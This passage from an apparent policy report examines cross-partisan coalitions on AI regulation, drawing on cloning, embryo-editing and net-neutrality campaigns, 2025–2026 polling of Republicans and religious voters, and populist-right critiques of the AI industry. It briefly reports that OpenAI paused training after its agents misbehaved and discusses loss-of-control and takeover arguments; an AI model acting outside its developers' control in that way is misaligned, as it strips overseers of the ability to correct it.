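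The Senate was harder because the ban needed 60 votes there. BioCentury's *Senate cloning vote deferred* (2001) reported that in December 2001 Republican leaders gave up on forcing a vote on even a six-month moratorium on cloning because they could not find 60 senators. By the following spring, an activist against cloning counted 42 senators for the full ban, while Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, said nearly 60 wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning but protect the research. Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover* reported both counts, which came from interested parties. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reported that about twelve senators were undecided. If the first two counts were roughly right, neither camp had the votes to pass its own bill, but both could block the other's.

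President George W. Bush publicly urged the Senate to ban all human cloning but could not break the deadlock. In June 2002 Sam Brownback, the Kansas Republican leading the effort in the Senate, refused the Democrats' terms for a debate. He had proposed a two-year moratorium and then tried to add a ban on patents for human organisms to a terrorism insurance bill. Senators voted 65 to 31 to limit debate on the insurance bill, which kept out all unrelated amendments, as Russo explains in *Cloning ban delayed*. The House passed a full ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, but the Senate again did not vote on it.

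Both camps wanted to outlaw the cloning of babies, but Congress did not pass even that ban. The narrower bills would have let scientists create any number of cloned embryos but made it a federal crime to implant one in a womb. National Right to Life, the leading anti-abortion organisation, dismissed them as "clone and kill" measures in *Senate Girds for Historic Debate on Human Embryo Farms*, and an opponent of abortion could reasonably consider them worse than no law. Critics on the left who worried mostly about cloned babies had less reason to insist on a full ban, and by backing one they helped defeat the ban on cloning babies that nearly everyone wanted.

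### Two riders on spending bills

A rider is a clause that legislators add to a bill about something else, often one of the annual bills that fund the government. It can forbid an agency to spend money on an activity, which in practice stops the agency from doing it. Rejecting the whole bill could leave the agency without money, so opponents usually have to remove the rider before the final vote.

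After the cloning ban stalled, Weldon proposed a rider on a much narrower question. His July 2003 amendment barred the Patent Office from spending money to issue patents "on claims directed to or encompassing a human organism". Weldon's speeches, which Smith placed in the Congressional Record (*America Invents Act*, 2011), show how carefully he limited the change. When David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked whether the amendment would affect existing stem cell patents, Weldon said no, and the House accepted it without objection.

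The Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's main lobby, then campaigned against the rider, arguing that it could also block patents on stem cell lines and medical products. Weldon replied that it only restated the Patent Office's existing practice, and the head of that office confirmed this in writing. But an industry representative admitted to the Los Angeles Times (2003) that, without the rider, the law might allow patents on genetically modified embryos even if the Patent Office refused to grant them. Congress enacted the rider in early 2004, renewed it every year and made it permanent in 2011, as National Right to Life News recounts.

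In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported editing the genes of human embryos. Within months, House Republicans had added a rider to the bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the Washington Examiner's *House takes stand on genetically modified humans*. Congress passed the rider that December. It bars the FDA from considering applications for research that deliberately gives a human embryo genetic changes which later generations could inherit. Because clinical trials of new treatments need the FDA's clearance, nobody can lawfully start such a trial in the United States.

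Abortion opponents supported the rider, and so did the Center for Genetics and Society, which is well to their left. They didn't need a formal coalition because each could defend an existing clause.

In May 2019, after Democrats took the House, a subcommittee dropped the rider from its draft. Scientists and ethicists who opposed the rider argued that the FDA should be free to review these proposals as it reviews others, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Congress renews ban on editing human embryos* (2019). Some were especially interested in mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors use part of a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on certain diseases. The rider also blocks this procedure because the child inherits DNA from three people.

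Less than two weeks later, the full Appropriations Committee restored the rider by voice vote, on a motion by Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican. BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019) reported that several Democrats supported it reluctantly and asked for a study of mitochondrial replacement. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* welcomed the decision as a bipartisan agreement. Democrats had a majority on the committee, but those who disliked the rider would have had to publicly defend something their opponents could call genetically modified babies.

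Congress has kept the rider since then, including in its spending law for fiscal year 2024. It has never made the restriction permanent, as it did with Weldon's, so the ban would lapse if a year's spending law left it out. The ban mainly hurts researchers and families who carry mitochondrial disease, because the FDA cannot evaluate a trial that might help them.

### Net neutrality, 2006

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without slowing some websites or charging others for faster delivery. In 2006 Congress was rewriting telecommunications law, and the telephone and cable companies wanted a bill that didn't require net neutrality.

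The SavetheInternet.com Coalition, which launched that April, opposed them. It eventually had more than 700 member organisations, ranging from the American Library Association to Gun Owners of America. Free Press, a foundation-funded media-reform group, coordinated it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities Urged to Monitor Congress Internet Debate*. Its most surprising partners were MoveOn, a progressive campaigning organisation, and the Christian Coalition.

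Joan Blades of MoveOn and Michele Combs of the Christian Coalition had become friends at retreats, and Common Dreams (2010) credits Blades with the idea of working together. In Free Press' *One Million Americans Urge Senate to Save the Internet*, Combs said she wanted a free marketplace of ideas in which her supporters could be heard, and Blades said much the same about hers. Both organisations relied on the internet to reach their members, so they had the same reason for pursuing their goal, unlike the partners in the cloning campaign, who shared only a goal.

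They also had a bill to support, sponsored by the Republican Olympia Snowe and the Democrat Byron Dorgan. In June 2006 the two women joined the senators to deliver more than a million petitions and letters. Blades told the writer Paul Rogat Loeb that people pay more attention when two opponents agree, which is close to what Phinney found in the welfare fight. Loeb admires the partnership and gives it a good deal of credit for the result.

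The campaign blocked the telecommunications bill but did not win a neutrality law. The Senate Commerce Committee split 11 to 11 on adding the neutrality rule to the bill, so the amendment failed. The committee then approved the bill without it, but supporters could not get the 60 votes to pass it in the full Senate. Snowe and Dorgan's bill didn't pass either.

Hawaii Reporter's *Net Ignorance of the Christian Coalition* criticised the group's support for net neutrality, accusing it of joining a "far-left activist group" to expand federal control of the internet. Other conservatives had already organised against net neutrality in May 2006 and claimed to speak for more than three million members (*Conservatives band against Net neutrality* (2006)). By 2008, twelve conservative and Christian groups were lobbying against the Christian Coalition's position, as Christianity Today's *Net Neutrality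 Divides Christian Conservative Groups* reported.

The alliance helped win the fight in 2006 but didn't keep net neutrality from becoming a partisan issue. Democrats adopted the cause, and by February 2007 every major Democratic presidential candidate had endorsed it, according to *Oppose Net Neutrality at Your Peril* (Karr, 2007). Regulators appointed by Democratic presidents later imposed neutrality rules, Republican appointees repealed them in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck down a restored version in January 2025.

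### What carries over to AI

| Campaign | Text the partners shared | Who held the decisive votes | Result | Cost to the partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene and animal patents, 1995 | A statement of principle | Congress, where no bill appeared | No law; a court ended patents on natural human genes in 2013 | Criticism for following Rifkin |
| Human cloning, 2001–2003 | A ban on cloning for birth and for research | The Senate, which needed 60 votes | No federal ban of either kind | A split among feminists; loss of the narrower ban |
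| Heritable embryo changes, from 2015 | A limit on FDA spending | The House Appropriations Committee in 2019 | A ban that Congress must renew yearly | Little for supporters; patients lose possible trials |
| Net neutrality, 2006 | A neutrality bill | The Senate, which needed 60 votes | The rival bill failed; no neutrality law | Attacks on the Christian Coalition from other conservatives |

The four cases mostly fit the expectation that mixed alliances block laws more easily than they pass them, though they are too few to establish a rule. The riders are the exception, and they passed partly because they changed little. The Patent Office already refused patents on human beings, and no American company was selling treatments that altered embryos. A narrow AI prohibition could pass for the same reason if it covered something that nobody yet depends on, such as letting an AI system decide whether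 to launch nuclear weapons. The proposed prohibition of superintelligence is different because some of the country's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

Riders also work best when a company needs an agency's permission. Congress can stop trials of modified embryos by telling the FDA not to read the applications, but a developer doesn't need a federal licence to train an AI model, so there is no equivalent application to block. AI safety advocates could still use a rider to restrain the government itself, for example by forbidding the Justice Department to spend money on suing states over their AI laws. The industry's allies used the same method when they put the moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill.

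The cloning campaign is the clearest warning about the scope of a coalition's demands. Its members agreed on the most ambitious version of the ban, and their most determined partner would not accept less. AI safety advocates could face the same choice over a law that let companies continue under supervision. Those who want safeguards would consider it progress, but those who want a halt might see it as official permission for what they are trying to stop. The FRONTIER Act could divide family-policy groups from safety advocates in a similar way. The partners would benefit from agreeing beforehand on which partial laws they would accept, because they would have little time to do so during a Senate deadlock.

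For AI safety advocates, a church body's formal position may be worth more than a long list of prominent names, even if it takes longer to obtain and is milder. Many of Rifkin's signers could speak only for themselves, while the Southern Baptists passed a resolution by an overwhelming vote and were still acting on it in 2013.

Cloning opponents had some advantages that the AI alliance lacks, so the biotechnology cases make such an alliance look easier than it is. Abortion opponents brought an established organisation and, by their own count, 42 senators to the fight over cloning, while Leicht says the Republican party has "no AI safety senators". Cloning opponents could also point out that many other countries had already banned the practice, whereas opponents of AI regulation say that restraint would give China an advantage.

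The money is different too. Biotechnology companies were defending future research, and hardly anyone was earning a living from cloned embryos. The closest comparison is the net neutrality fight, in which a campaign supporter complained in The Washington Times (2006) that telecommunications companies were spending millions of dollars on lobbying. But the neutrality campaign also had wealthy businesses on its side. Google, Amazon and Yahoo backed it because they didn't want to pay for faster delivery. The AI industry's two super PACs began in 2025 with pledges of up to $200 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose sceptics.

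Bush supported a cloning ban and his administration endorsed Weldon's patent rider, while Trump has dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax. The cloning ban failed even with Bush's support, so an alliance seeking a new AI law under Trump has a harder task. A rider might avoid a direct confrontation, since Trump would have to veto a whole spending bill to stop it, but it would still need 60 votes in the Senate. In the Senate that sits until January 2027, at least thirteen Republicans would have to vote for a clause that Trump opposes. At least four would have to do so in the next Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats.

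## What surveys show about religious and conservative Americans

Polls using many different questions have found that most Republican voters want safety rules for AI. Republicans are more divided on whether AI could destroy humanity, and the results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The evidence on religious Americans is limited.

News reports often conflate four attitudes: concern about AI, belief in catastrophic risk, support for rules or a slowdown, and trust in the government to regulate. Someone can dislike AI without thinking it could kill everyone, or want strict rules without trusting Washington to write them. A poll about general unease is therefore a poor guide to whether conservatives would support a halt to superintelligence development. Groups that campaign on AI paid for several of the polls described here and chose the questions, so those results are most trustworthy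 where independent pollsters found something similar.

### Concern about AI

In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, a report by the non-partisan polling organisation Pew Research Center. The national figure has hardly changed since. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. Another 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited.

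Other polls from 2026 show the parties moving apart. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing "too fast", including about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans, according to KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March, 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

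Most of the change in opinion seems to be among Democrats. About two thirds of Democrats are now highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, while about four in ten Republicans are (an earlier AP poll, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Republicans' opinion of AI companies improved between 2024 and May 2026 on at least one measure, the Axios Harris rankings of corporate reputation. The two parties held roughly the same opinion of the companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them (Washington Times, 2026).

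Steve Bannon's hostility to the AI industry may not be typical of the voters he wants to speak for. In a Fox News poll of 17 to 20 April 2026, 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, as did 57 percent of those who identify as MAGA (Fox News (2026)). Sixty-one percent of Democrats had an unfavourable view. The four-point difference among Republicans is too small to mean much in a poll of about 1,000 voters, but the poll gives no evidence that the populist base likes AI less than other Republicans do.

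### Belief in catastrophic risk

YouGov has the most useful comparison over time. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals, at 45 percent to 42 percent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the figures were 44 percent for conservatives and 61 percent for liberals.

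Conservative concern about extinction has therefore stayed at the same level for three years, despite the spread of chatbots and many public warnings. Trump's enthusiasm for AI and the safety movement's outreach to the right either had no effect on it or cancelled each other out. If poll answers count as support, the movement's new supporters have come from the left.

Politico's mid-September 2026 poll showed a smaller gap. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online and grouped them by their 2024 vote. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent of Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 17 percent saw a significant risk, and 27 percent saw a moderate one. Among Kamala Harris's voters, the figures were 17, 26 and 29 percent. In total, 61 percent of Trump voters and 72 percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze,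 a conservative outlet, fairly presented this as a fear that both sides share.

Estimates for the whole public differ by more than the parties do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June, only 27 percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The alarming news between the two polls may explain part of the difference. The wording of the questions probably explains most of it, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. Advocates who cite the 73 percent as the share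 of Americans who expect a catastrophe are misusing the number.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. MIRI's argument is about autonomous agents, so many people who fear for human survival may have a different threat in mind.

### Support for rules and for a slowdown

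Republicans and Democrats are much closer on regulation than on how they feel about AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy think tank, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from 15 to 18 May 2026 in which voters chose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, included a similar choice between safety and innovation. Its results sheet names no sponsor.

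The AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls to make the case for AI safety measures, asked about a more specific proposal, a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), and the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives the results by party. Politico asked about the strongest proposal, a pause.

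| Position | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if development slows | Gallup | 79% | 88% |
| Put the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | 77% | 83% |
| Put safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 73% | 80% |
| Review advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 64% | 76% |
| Pause AI development to reduce risks | Politico, September 2026 (The Blaze) | 44% (Trump voters) | 58% (Harris voters) |

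Republican support falls as proposals become more demanding. Respondents can say they prefer safety to innovation without committing to anything, and hardly any want to be against safety. Pausing development would require an obvious sacrifice, and Trump voters were nearly evenly split on whether to pause, with 40 percent wanting development to continue.

The choice of options also matters here. Politico reported only two positions besides "don't know", so someone who wanted AI companies to slow down had to choose between pausing and carrying on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent of its respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll of 18 September, similarly found that most Americans want slower development but not a stop. Groups that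 ask for safeguards can therefore claim broad conservative support, and MIRI, which wants a halt, can claim a large minority.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, reported stronger results from a survey of 2,000 adults that it ran just before publishing the call. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters wanted strong regulation and that a majority opposed developing human-level AI until developers could prove it safe and controllable. Half thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", according to the institute's fuller analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Even an optimist about AI could agree with that statement, because it assumes that proper safeguards are missing.

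Competition with China, the tech right's main argument against AI regulation, appeals more to Republicans than to Democrats. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, with majorities for caution "across the board".

### One poll, two wordings

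Preemption is harder to poll because few voters have heard of it and the pollster has to explain it. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, asked 1,022 voters about it in two ways during the 2025 budget fight. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports the results.

One question described the moratorium as a provision of the budget bill, and 50 percent of Republicans opposed it while 31 percent supported it. The other question was whether Congress should refrain from blocking state laws on AI and technology because doing so could weaken protections for children and teenagers online. On that question, 68 percent of Republicans opposed preemption, 18 points more than on the first. Among all voters, opposition was 59 percent on the first question and 70 percent on the second.

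Besides the difference over children, the second question left out the budget bill, which was Trump's own, and asked about technology in general rather than AI. It also gave a reason to oppose preemption but none to support it. A supporter of preemption would have mentioned the cost of complying with fifty different laws, and might have got a very different number. The 50 percent figure is the better estimate of what Republicans thought before hearing any arguments, while the 68 percent is closer to what opponents of preemption could hope for if their argument went unanswered.

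The Institute for Family Studies, which had also campaigned against preemption, got results close to those from the plainer wording. In June 2025, it and YouGov polled 763 people who had voted in 2024 and found 55 percent against the moratorium, 18 percent for it and 27 percent unsure (Institute for Family Studies). Trump voters opposed it by a margin of more than 20 points. In November, when House Republicans considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported 57 percent against and 19 percent for. That question described Congress as "adding a provision to a military spending bill", which some people would dislike whatever the provision was (Institute for Family Studies).

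Both sponsors wanted the answer they got, but two different organisations found Republican opposition ahead by about 20 points, so the direction is probably right. Many respondents in the institute's first poll were unsure, however, so this opposition may not be a settled conviction.

The institute later surveyed voters in several states, including Utah and Michigan, and says it made its questions as neutral as possible (Institute for Family Studies). Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. Voters also agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen (Institute for Family Studies). The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so this result cannot show whether the pope persuaded anyone.

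### Trust in the government to regulate

Republicans currently have more trust in the federal government to regulate AI than Democrats do, despite conservatives' reputation for distrusting federal regulators. In a Pew survey from spring 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (The Next Web, 2026). Pew asked a different question in its survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, published in June (Pew Research Center, 2026). In that survey, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Democrats were more sceptical of the government than Republicans were, which Pew called a change from earlier years (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

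The most likely explanation is that people trust regulators more when their own party appoints them. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63 percent of all voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, about the same as in 2023, when Joe Biden was president (Fox News). If that explanation is right, Republican trust could disappear in 2029 if a Democrat wins the presidency.

Republicans still have limited trust in government and their own party to handle AI. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found them divided on whether government policy would achieve this. In the September AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans thought their party better able than the Democrats to handle AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party. Such voters may want AI companies to face consequences without wanting a new federal agency. State laws and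 lawsuits by injured families would suit them better, and family-policy groups and Republican governors tend to defend both.

### How much the issue matters to voters

The Argument's poll also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6 percent named AI. Jain points out that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it. By that count, about nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely considered at least two other issues more important.

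Some respondents who call extinction from AI "likely" may not believe it. Their answer has no consequences for them, and they may use the question to express a dislike of AI. Others may believe it but see nothing that a politician could do. So a legislator who reads that a quarter of voters fear extinction has little reason to expect them to base their votes on that fear.

AI looks far more important to voters when the pollster brings it up. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath's memo for the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, reports that 81 percent of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A respondent who cares only about jobs would say yes to that. The high figure in NBC's November exit poll has a similar weakness, because the question named AI and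 combined it with data centers, a local grievance. AI may really have become more important to voters between June and November, given how much happened, but these polls can't measure by how much.

### Whether religion makes a difference

Survey results by party are a poor substitute for results by religion. White evangelicals are a large part of the Republican electorate, but so are people who rarely go to church, and many Black Protestants and Hispanic Catholics vote for Democrats. An average for all Republicans doesn't show whether the devout among them disagree sharply with the rest or not at all.

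The April Fox News poll gives one figure for a religious group, the 52 percent of Catholic voters who had a favourable view of AI. That was almost the same as the share of Republicans. A poll of that size usually includes around 200 Catholics, which makes the margin of error about seven points, so Catholics may have leaned slightly either way. Pope Leo had been warning about AI for almost a year by then, but the figure doesn't separate Catholics who attend Mass every week, who are the most likely to have heard him, from those who never go.

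To tell whether religion itself affects views on AI, researchers have to compare people who are otherwise alike. Regular churchgoers are on average older and more Republican than other Americans, so any difference in their views could come from age or party. Even the effect of age is uncertain. Fox News found in early 2026 that voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast, but AP-NORC found in September that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

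Clearer Thinking, an organisation that builds tools for better reasoning, tried to separate such influences in October 2025. It asked people about sixteen possible concerns, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, and used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Spirituality and being a woman were the only traits with a noticeable effect on overall concern, and both effects were small. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect. Together, the traits explained only 8 percent of the variation between people.

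This is weak evidence about churchgoers, because many people who call themselves spiritual avoid organised religion. The survey also predates most of the divergence between the parties, so its finding about politics may be out of date. It does suggest that it would be a mistake to assume religious Americans are unusually afraid of AI or unusually calm about it. Pew already records its survey panelists' religion and how often they attend services, so it could probably give a much better answer than these polls do.

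### Whether Trump changed Republican minds

Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September 2026 had most of the features of a strong elite cue. His supporters already knew the word, and he blamed the alarm on "Radical Left Dumocrats", as The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* recounts. He made the claim again that weekend. If Republicans take their view of AI from him, their concern should have fallen over the following weeks.

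No pollster appears to have published Republicans' answers to the same question about catastrophic risk from shortly before and shortly after the posts. YouGov's figure of 44 percent for conservatives was online by 15 September, so it reflects opinion before most people could have reacted. Politico's interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, so some took place before the posts and some after. AP-NORC's interviews came afterwards, but its report gives no earlier Republican figure. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But that question isn't about catastrophe, and a rise among Democrats could have offset a fall among Republicans.

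Two of the polls in the table come closest to a before-and-after comparison. In May, 77 percent of Republicans put the public interest before innovation, and in the two days after the posts, 73 percent put safety before innovation. The polls used different wording and different samples, and the four-point gap is within the margin of error for either group of Republicans. The comparison would still have shown a collapse in Republican support for safety, but it could have missed a modest decline, and two days is very little time for a cue to spread.

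The September survey also shows that Republicans connected the issue only loosely with Trump. Seventy-seven percent of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were not sure. Asked what Trump put first, 42 percent said innovation and 28 percent said safety. Many Republicans thus disagreed with the president's priorities without holding it against him, and some did not realize they disagreed. Once such voters learn where he stands, they could still adopt his position, or they could decide that he is wrong, as some Republican donors feared. "While AI may not kill us all, it might kill vulnerable Republicans this year," one of them told Politico.

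Republicans were also hearing from others. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Elon Musk had just endorsed a slowdown, and later in the month OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had misbehaved. Cues from a party's leaders work best when the leaders agree, and here they did not. So much happened in two weeks that even a perfect series of polls could not have isolated the effect of one man's posts. An experiment could isolate it by showing the posts to a randomly chosen group of Republicans and not to others. Failing that, YouGov could repeat its question and see whether conservatives are still at 44 percent.

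## What populist-right critics say about AI

Republicans can hear the case against the AI industry on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, which airs for two hours each morning and two hours each evening. Bannon sides with Trump on most subjects. In CBS News' *Steve Bannon on the GOP and the midterms*, he ranks Trump with Washington and Lincoln and says he led the effort to get Trump to run for a third term. But he also says "I'm not conservative", and he would happily use the government to break up large companies.

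Joe Allen, the programme's "transhumanist editor", covers transhumanism, the belief that technology can and should take people beyond human limits. He wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen set up lights and sound for concerts until the pandemic ended that work in 2020, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Dolina Krzemowa buduje cyfrowego Antychrysta”. Kaznodzieja straszy AI*. Rachel Bovard, who works at a conservative policy institute in Washington, is more moderate and welcomes AI as a tool. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* also counts the broadcaster Tucker Carlson among the right-wing figures who resent Big Tech.

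Together, these critics and like-minded magazines make five arguments. A person can accept one and reject the others. Only the argument that nobody can control AI is close to MIRI's.

### Power in private hands

Becker's *Steve Bannon*, a transcript of an October 2025 interview, records Bannon's main complaint. He says the government let technology companies become monopolies under Barack Obama. In his view, their owners do not believe in the nation-state and see the world as a set of networks that they run. He argues that when companies that powerful join with the state, America has copied the Chinese Communist Party. He wants the government to enforce antitrust law and break the companies up. Parts of the left would agree, and Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* traces one of Bannon's terms for the problem to the left-wing economist Yanis Varoufakis.

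Safety advocates also object that a few companies are taking risks on everyone's behalf without asking. But MIRI's argument applies to any developer of superintelligence, including small or patriotic ones. Bannon expects breaking up these companies to release entrepreneurial energy. A break-up could make the problem MIRI describes worse, because more companies racing to build the same thing would be harder to supervise, and each would have less room to slow down.

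### Work and family

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reported that Bannon told his listeners to expect mass unemployment, especially among people under 30. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Tucker Carlson that customer-service workers will lose their jobs to AI.

Populist-right critics of AI also say that employers will cut jobs regardless of the harm to a town or a generation, and that families depend on decent wages. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) says conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect both families and wages. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* argues that if a machine has every answer and every skill, people have less reason to listen to their elders or master a craft, and that higher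 wages would not make up for this loss.

Jon Stokes, who co-founded an AI company, interviewed Bannon and Bovard for his Blaze Media essay *Silicon Rebellion*, in which he doubts the most dramatic forecasts about AI. He notes that when Amodei says AI could do everyone's work, Amodei is also telling investors that Anthropic's potential market is the whole world's payroll. Stokes still expects many junior jobs to disappear, because his own company no longer hires junior programmers. From the New World, a pro-technology publication, questions the nostalgia behind the argument about jobs, arguing that the factory jobs some conservatives miss were themselves a product of new technology and replaced deadlier work such as mining.

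MIRI also thinks AI will be able to do any intellectual work, but the argument about jobs holds even if AI can only answer customers' calls. A system that obeys its owner perfectly may displace workers faster than one that doesn't. Protecting workers or limiting where employers can use AI would still leave companies free to train more capable models.

### Surveillance and censorship

Allen says data centers bring mass surveillance and mass manipulation. He objects to the White House's AI-generated pictures of robots, saying Americans will reasonably suspect that robot soldiers "will not always be pointed outward".

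The fear of censorship comes from experience with social media. An essay in The Washington Stand, a Christian news site, says technology companies suppressed news stories and coordinated with government officials during political controversies. It concludes that the battle over AI is about who decides what citizens can find out.

Stokes explains how developers could build such control into a chatbot. They first train a model on a vast amount of text, then have people rate its answers so that it learns which kind to give. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this second step fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the raters and the researchers. Stokes likens the choice of training texts to a dispute over which books belong in a canon.

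On this subject the critics and the safety advocates could easily become opponents. A large part of alignment is getting a model to follow its developers' intentions, and a conservative who distrusts the developers has reason to fear that alignment will succeed. Privacy laws would address some of the complaint. Stokes also wants to keep AI in a form that anyone can run and modify. This worries many safety advocates because a developer cannot recall such a model once somebody misuses it.

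### Replacing or remaking people

Some technologists talk about AI replacing humanity. Compact's *Conservatives must resist AI accelerationism* quotes Rich Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, who told a 2023 conference that people should embrace succession by AI and prepare for it. It also quotes Larry Page, a founder of Google, as calling the replacement of humans "the next stage of evolution".

Bannon sees a slower version of the same thing in human enhancement. He told Becker that parents would want enhanced children who could get into Harvard, and that people who refused enhancement because they believe God made them in his image would be at a disadvantage. Bovard distinguishes AI that helps people with human activities from AI that replaces their knowledge, relationships or craft. In a 2025 speech quoted by Stokes, she traced transhumanism to the serpent in Genesis, who promised Eve that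 she and Adam would be like gods.

The argument depends on two premises, that influential people in the industry want to surpass humanity and that this would be wrong even if it went smoothly. Two quotations are weak evidence of an industry's intentions, and Amodei has asked for slower development because he fears losing control. Many safety advocates do not hold the moral premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, fears superintelligence but has defended transhumanism. By contrast, Compact's *The AI apocalypse is already here* argues that AI would do moral and cultural harm even if someone could guarantee its safety.

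Some populist-right critics want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Compact's *On AI, Bernie is the last conservative* credits Bernie Sanders with a conservative instinct for proposing such a ban, along with a pause on AI development. Safety advocates could support the same ban, but some would lift it once a developer showed how to build superintelligence safely.

### Losing control

Bannon told Becker that three or four companies were heading for human-level AI "with no controls at all". He told Stokes that once people go down this path they cannot turn back, and that they are "summoning the demon". Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) traces that phrase to a 2014 interview with Elon Musk. It also describes right-wing concern about the singularity, the hypothetical point when AI can improve itself and its progress becomes uncontrollable.

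Apart from the demon, this argument is close to MIRI's, which is that companies are building something more capable than people, that they cannot control it, and that there may be no second chance. MIRI expects such a system to be indifferent to people rather than evil. On either view, it makes sense to demand that someone other than the companies decide whether to go ahead. The American Mind's *A conservative approach to AGI* is more hopeful, arguing that AI will stay under human control if people act with the wisdom of tradition. MIRI would answer that wisdom is little help to developers who cannot choose their systems' goals.

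Both groups also distrust self-regulation. "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything," Bannon said of AI executives in November 2025, in a broadcast that Media Matters transcribed in *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”*. For *VIRTUAL DEBATE*, an April 2026 event, Allen took the side that AI companies cannot manage themselves and that government must step in.

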